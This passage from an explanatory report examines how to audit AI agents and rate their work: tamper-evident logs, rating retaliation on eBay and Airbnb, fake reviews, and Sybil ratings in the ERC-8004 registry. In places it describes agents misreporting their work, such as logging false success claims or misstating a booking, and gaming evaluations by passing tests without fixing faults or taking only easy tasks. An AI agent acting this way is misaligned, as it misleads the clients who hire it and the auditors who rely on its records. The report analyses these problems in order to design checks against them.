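5. Anyone who submits an entry should get a signed receipt. If the entry never appears under a later checkpoint, the holder can publish the receipt as evidence that the registry left it out.
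6. Independent *witnesses* check that each new version of the log extends the one they last saw. They then sign the root themselves and publish their signatures where the registry can't edit them.

The tree lets a reader check for an entry with little computation. To confirm that a log of eight entries contains entry 3, a reader needs only the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. In a log of a million entries, the same check takes about 20 hashes.

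Without witnesses, the registry could rewrite an old entry, recompute every later hash and sign a new root. It could also show one history to customers and another to the agent. A witness that had signed the earlier root would detect the change, and readers could detect the conflicting histories by comparing the roots they had seen. But these checks fail if the registry controls all the witnesses.

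Readers also need a key they have reason to trust. A forger can invent a history, sign it with a new key and send both in one file, and every signature in the file will be valid. The draft therefore requires readers to get at least one key from outside the file. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the project's own software at first checked a signature with a key from the file it was testing. A registry with more than 600 agents already uses the design, but as of August nobody else had built a working verifier from the draft alone.

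### What a log cannot prove

A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since a certain time, but the entry may have been false when someone wrote it. Timestamps prevent an agent from inventing last year's history today, because the new entries would carry today's date. But the agent can still log "all work completed to a high standard" every Friday, whether or not it is true. If a thief steals an agent's key, the thief's entries look just like the agent's own until somebody revokes the key. Customers may also have complaints they never submitted, which a receipt can't reveal.

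*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that several parties keep records of the same event. When an assistant books a restaurant, for example, the user's software would record the request, the agent would record its decisions, and the booking service would record what it received. A shared identifier would link the three records. If the agent claimed to have booked a table for four, the service's record could show that the agent had asked for a table for two. The proposal is also an Internet-Draft, and its May version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

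Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish proof that a record existed at a given time, which a public log can supply, from evidence that the record is authentic. To establish authenticity, they suggest *remote attestation*, in which a computer provides signed evidence of what software it was running when it made the record. They also want the recorder to be independent of the agent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

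Comparing records helps only if the parties have different interests, because an agent and a fake customer run by the same operator will submit matching records. Even accurate records may show that an agent delivered a report and received payment without showing whether the report was any good. Most ledgers rely on customers' opinions to judge quality.

### Why ratings mislead

Customers who know the truth may still have reasons not to tell it. On eBay, for example, sellers could once retaliate against buyers who rated them badly. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70 percent of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49 percent of transactions, but both did so in 64 percent. The two ratings also agreed much more closely when the seller rated second (a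 correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). When a seller answered a negative rating with a negative rating, the median delay was about 18 hours.

Many unhappy buyers seem to have kept quiet. Two-thirds of rated users had a perfect record, although an earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of transactions. But the exchange of ratings also helped by getting more successful trades on record, because sellers who hoped for a positive rating often gave one first.

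To help eBay choose a remedy, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students trade for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 percent. The computer collected the buyer's payment, so sellers had nothing to complain about and any negative rating they gave was retaliation. A third of the students used eBay's existing rules. Another third rated their trading partners before seeing the partners' ratings of them. The rest used the existing rules, but buyers could add a separate rating that the seller did not see individually.

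| | Existing rules | Blind ratings | Extra rating by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Increase in gains from trade | (baseline) | 16% | 27% |

Under both new systems, buyers judged mediocre quality more harshly. Traders achieved 47 percent of the possible gains under the existing rules, and the last row shows the improvement relative to that. Only the improvement from the extra rating was statistically significant. eBay chose the extra rating, which Klein and colleagues later used to measure sellers' conduct.

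*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports an experiment on Airbnb's own site that compared users whose reviews appeared immediately with users whose reviews were hidden at first. The hidden reviews appeared once both sides had submitted theirs, or one or two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation, lowered ratings and led people to write more reviews, although blind ratings had reduced participation in the laboratory. Curiosity about the other person's review may explain the increase.

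But *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that this more candid record had no detectable effect on market outcomes, even in large samples. It also describes an Airbnb experiment that gave guests an incentive to leave reviews. The extra reviews were more negative than the others but less closely related to quality, so a platform can't assume that a harsher record is more accurate.

Ratings can also rise while service stays the same. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that average ratings had risen in five online marketplaces. In the marketplace with the most detailed data, they compared ratings with other signs of customer satisfaction and concluded that much of the rise was inflation. A fixed threshold, such as 4.6 stars for a badge, becomes easier to meet as ratings inflate.

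Some sellers buy good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests many of the products were poor. The reviewers typically bought the product and got their money back from the seller, so allowing only buyers to leave reviews would not have stopped them.

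### Who rates software agents

The ERC-8004 standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token on a blockchain, with a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores ratings, each a number with optional tags such as "uptime". The validation registry is meant for independent checks. For example, a validator could repeat the agent's work and lose a deposit if it reports the result falsely. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working validation registry on the three blockchains it studied up to mid-May 2026.

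An agent's ratings are attached to its token, which can be transferred. An owner can therefore sell a good reputation to someone who runs a completely different program under the same token number.

As first proposed, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. This kept strangers out, but an operator could still authorise fake clients of its own. The registry now in use has no such requirement. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet.

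*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. Over about ten weeks, 197 addresses wrote 980 ratings of these agents. One address wrote 645 of the ratings, or 66 percent, and the top three wrote 71 percent. The busiest address rated 576 agents, almost always under tags for "liveness" and "trust", and seems to have been an automated monitor, so the concentration doesn't prove fraud. Such a monitor may report accurately whether an agent is online, but its ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's work.

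*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers more than 155,000 ratings:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

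The researchers flagged raters whose wallets had received their first funds from a common source. This test could also flag strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange, but the largest groups reused the same scores and tags across agents, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

More recent counts are similar. Aspern, a commercial tracking site, reported at the start of December 2026 that ten addresses had written 34 percent of 911,582 ratings, and that 92 percent of rated agents had only one rater. The two research papers support the finding that a few addresses write a large share of the ratings, but they don't measure how many agents have a single rater. Few of the raters seem to be agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis, found that ratings came mainly from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rated each other.

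Honest ratings would also be hard to combine. Some raters enter a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others revenue in dollars. Even ratings that share the tag "review" mix the two scoring scales. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whatever ratings the reader selects, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

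Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this trick, but raising a score would still be cheap. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, lifting the average to a target τ takes

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. On Base, these would cost less than three cents in total. In fairness, there is little to steal so far. The median Base agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received only 70 cents.

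The researchers recommend fixed units for each tag, a median instead of an average, and a limit on each rater's influence, since one address had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also recommend tying ratings to proof of payment, which would help, but an operator can pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee, much as Maze users sent each other files to collect points. Fake sales become expensive only if somebody else keeps part of the money. If a platform took a 5 percent commission, 100 fake sales at $10 each would cost the operator $50.

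### A separate record for each kind of work

Even a true record of success can mislead someone hiring an agent. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, identify three reasons:

- An agent may optimise for the evaluation, for example by learning to pass the usual software tests without fixing the underlying fault.
- Competence at one task may not transfer to another, so a good debugger may be a poor security auditor.
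- Verification is uneven. A quick automated scan and an expert's review may both go into the record as one success.

An agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out.

Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each entry would state how someone checked the result and how strong that check was. A policy engine would use the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, what data it can access and how large a deposit it must pay.

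In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, but only ten security tasks, all checked by automated scanners. Another has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts confirmed that 85 percent of the audits succeeded. The first agent would probably have the higher overall score, but the second has the better record on the security cards.

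Separate cards are a sensible answer to the transfer problem, but they leave less evidence on each card. With 30 audits, the second agent's success rate of 85 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 68 to 94 percent. For the first agent's 500 debugging tasks, the range is about 89 to 94 percent. Separate cards also make every established agent a newcomer again when it takes up a new kind of work.

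Recording the strength of each check also helps, but Chishti and colleagues only rank the checks from weak to strong. They don't say how many automated passes are worth one expert review, which a platform would have to decide to combine the checks in one score. Their defence against agents that optimise for the evaluation is even weaker, since these agents get good cards by passing the tests. They suggest continually generating new tests and choosing verifiers at random to prevent collusion, but the verifiers would then need a record of their own reliability. The paper presents a design but no experiment, so we don't know whether the cards would improve hiring, let alone make agents work more carefully.

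### Privacy and false entries

Outsiders could find the suspicious ratings in ERC-8004 only because anyone can read the whole ledger. But that openness also exposes customers, since each rating shows which address dealt with which agent, and when. If the agent gives advice on bankruptcy, this record may be damaging even if the rating has no text.

A registry can keep the details elsewhere and publish only their hash, as *The Agent Record* proposes for agents' memories. Deleting the details later leaves only a string that means nothing by itself. The registry needs to add random characters to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could hash a list of likely names and diagnoses and look for a match. Other methods also have drawbacks. Chishti and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing, while adding random noise to the data weakens the evidence.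 Kühlewind and Birkholz would let authorised auditors retrieve records from a separate store. That protects customers' details, but other people can't use the records to make choices unless the auditors publish their findings.

A log that nobody can edit also preserves false accusations. Under ERC-8004, a rater can revoke a rating, which then remains visible but no longer counts in the built-in summary. Liu found no revocations among the 980 early ratings. Anyone can attach a reply, such as evidence of a refund, but a reply doesn't change the average. A malicious rating therefore keeps counting against an agent unless the rater revokes it or readers ignore ratings from that rater's address.

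*The Agent Record* lets anyone add a dispute that refers to the original claim, but they must state what would persuade them to withdraw the dispute. The registry is not allowed to calculate an overall score, so each reader has to weigh the claims and disputes. This could be hard for software agents, since the language models in *CoopEval* often cooperated less when they had fuller histories to read.

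Letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by mutual agreement can make the record less reliable. eBay used to remove a rating if both sides agreed. This gave sellers another reason to answer a negative rating with one of their own, which they could then offer to withdraw in exchange. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, tested this option in laboratory markets and found that it distorted the ratings and reduced both trust and trustworthiness.

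An independent reviewer could instead decide which entries are false, leave them visible and exclude them from the score. This requires an authority that everyone accepts, which ERC-8004's designers were trying to avoid. A simpler safeguard is to give old entries less weight. If a rating loses 10 percent of its weight every month, a false accusation has 28 percent of its original weight after a year. But true complaints lose weight at the same rate, so a cheat who waits also benefits.
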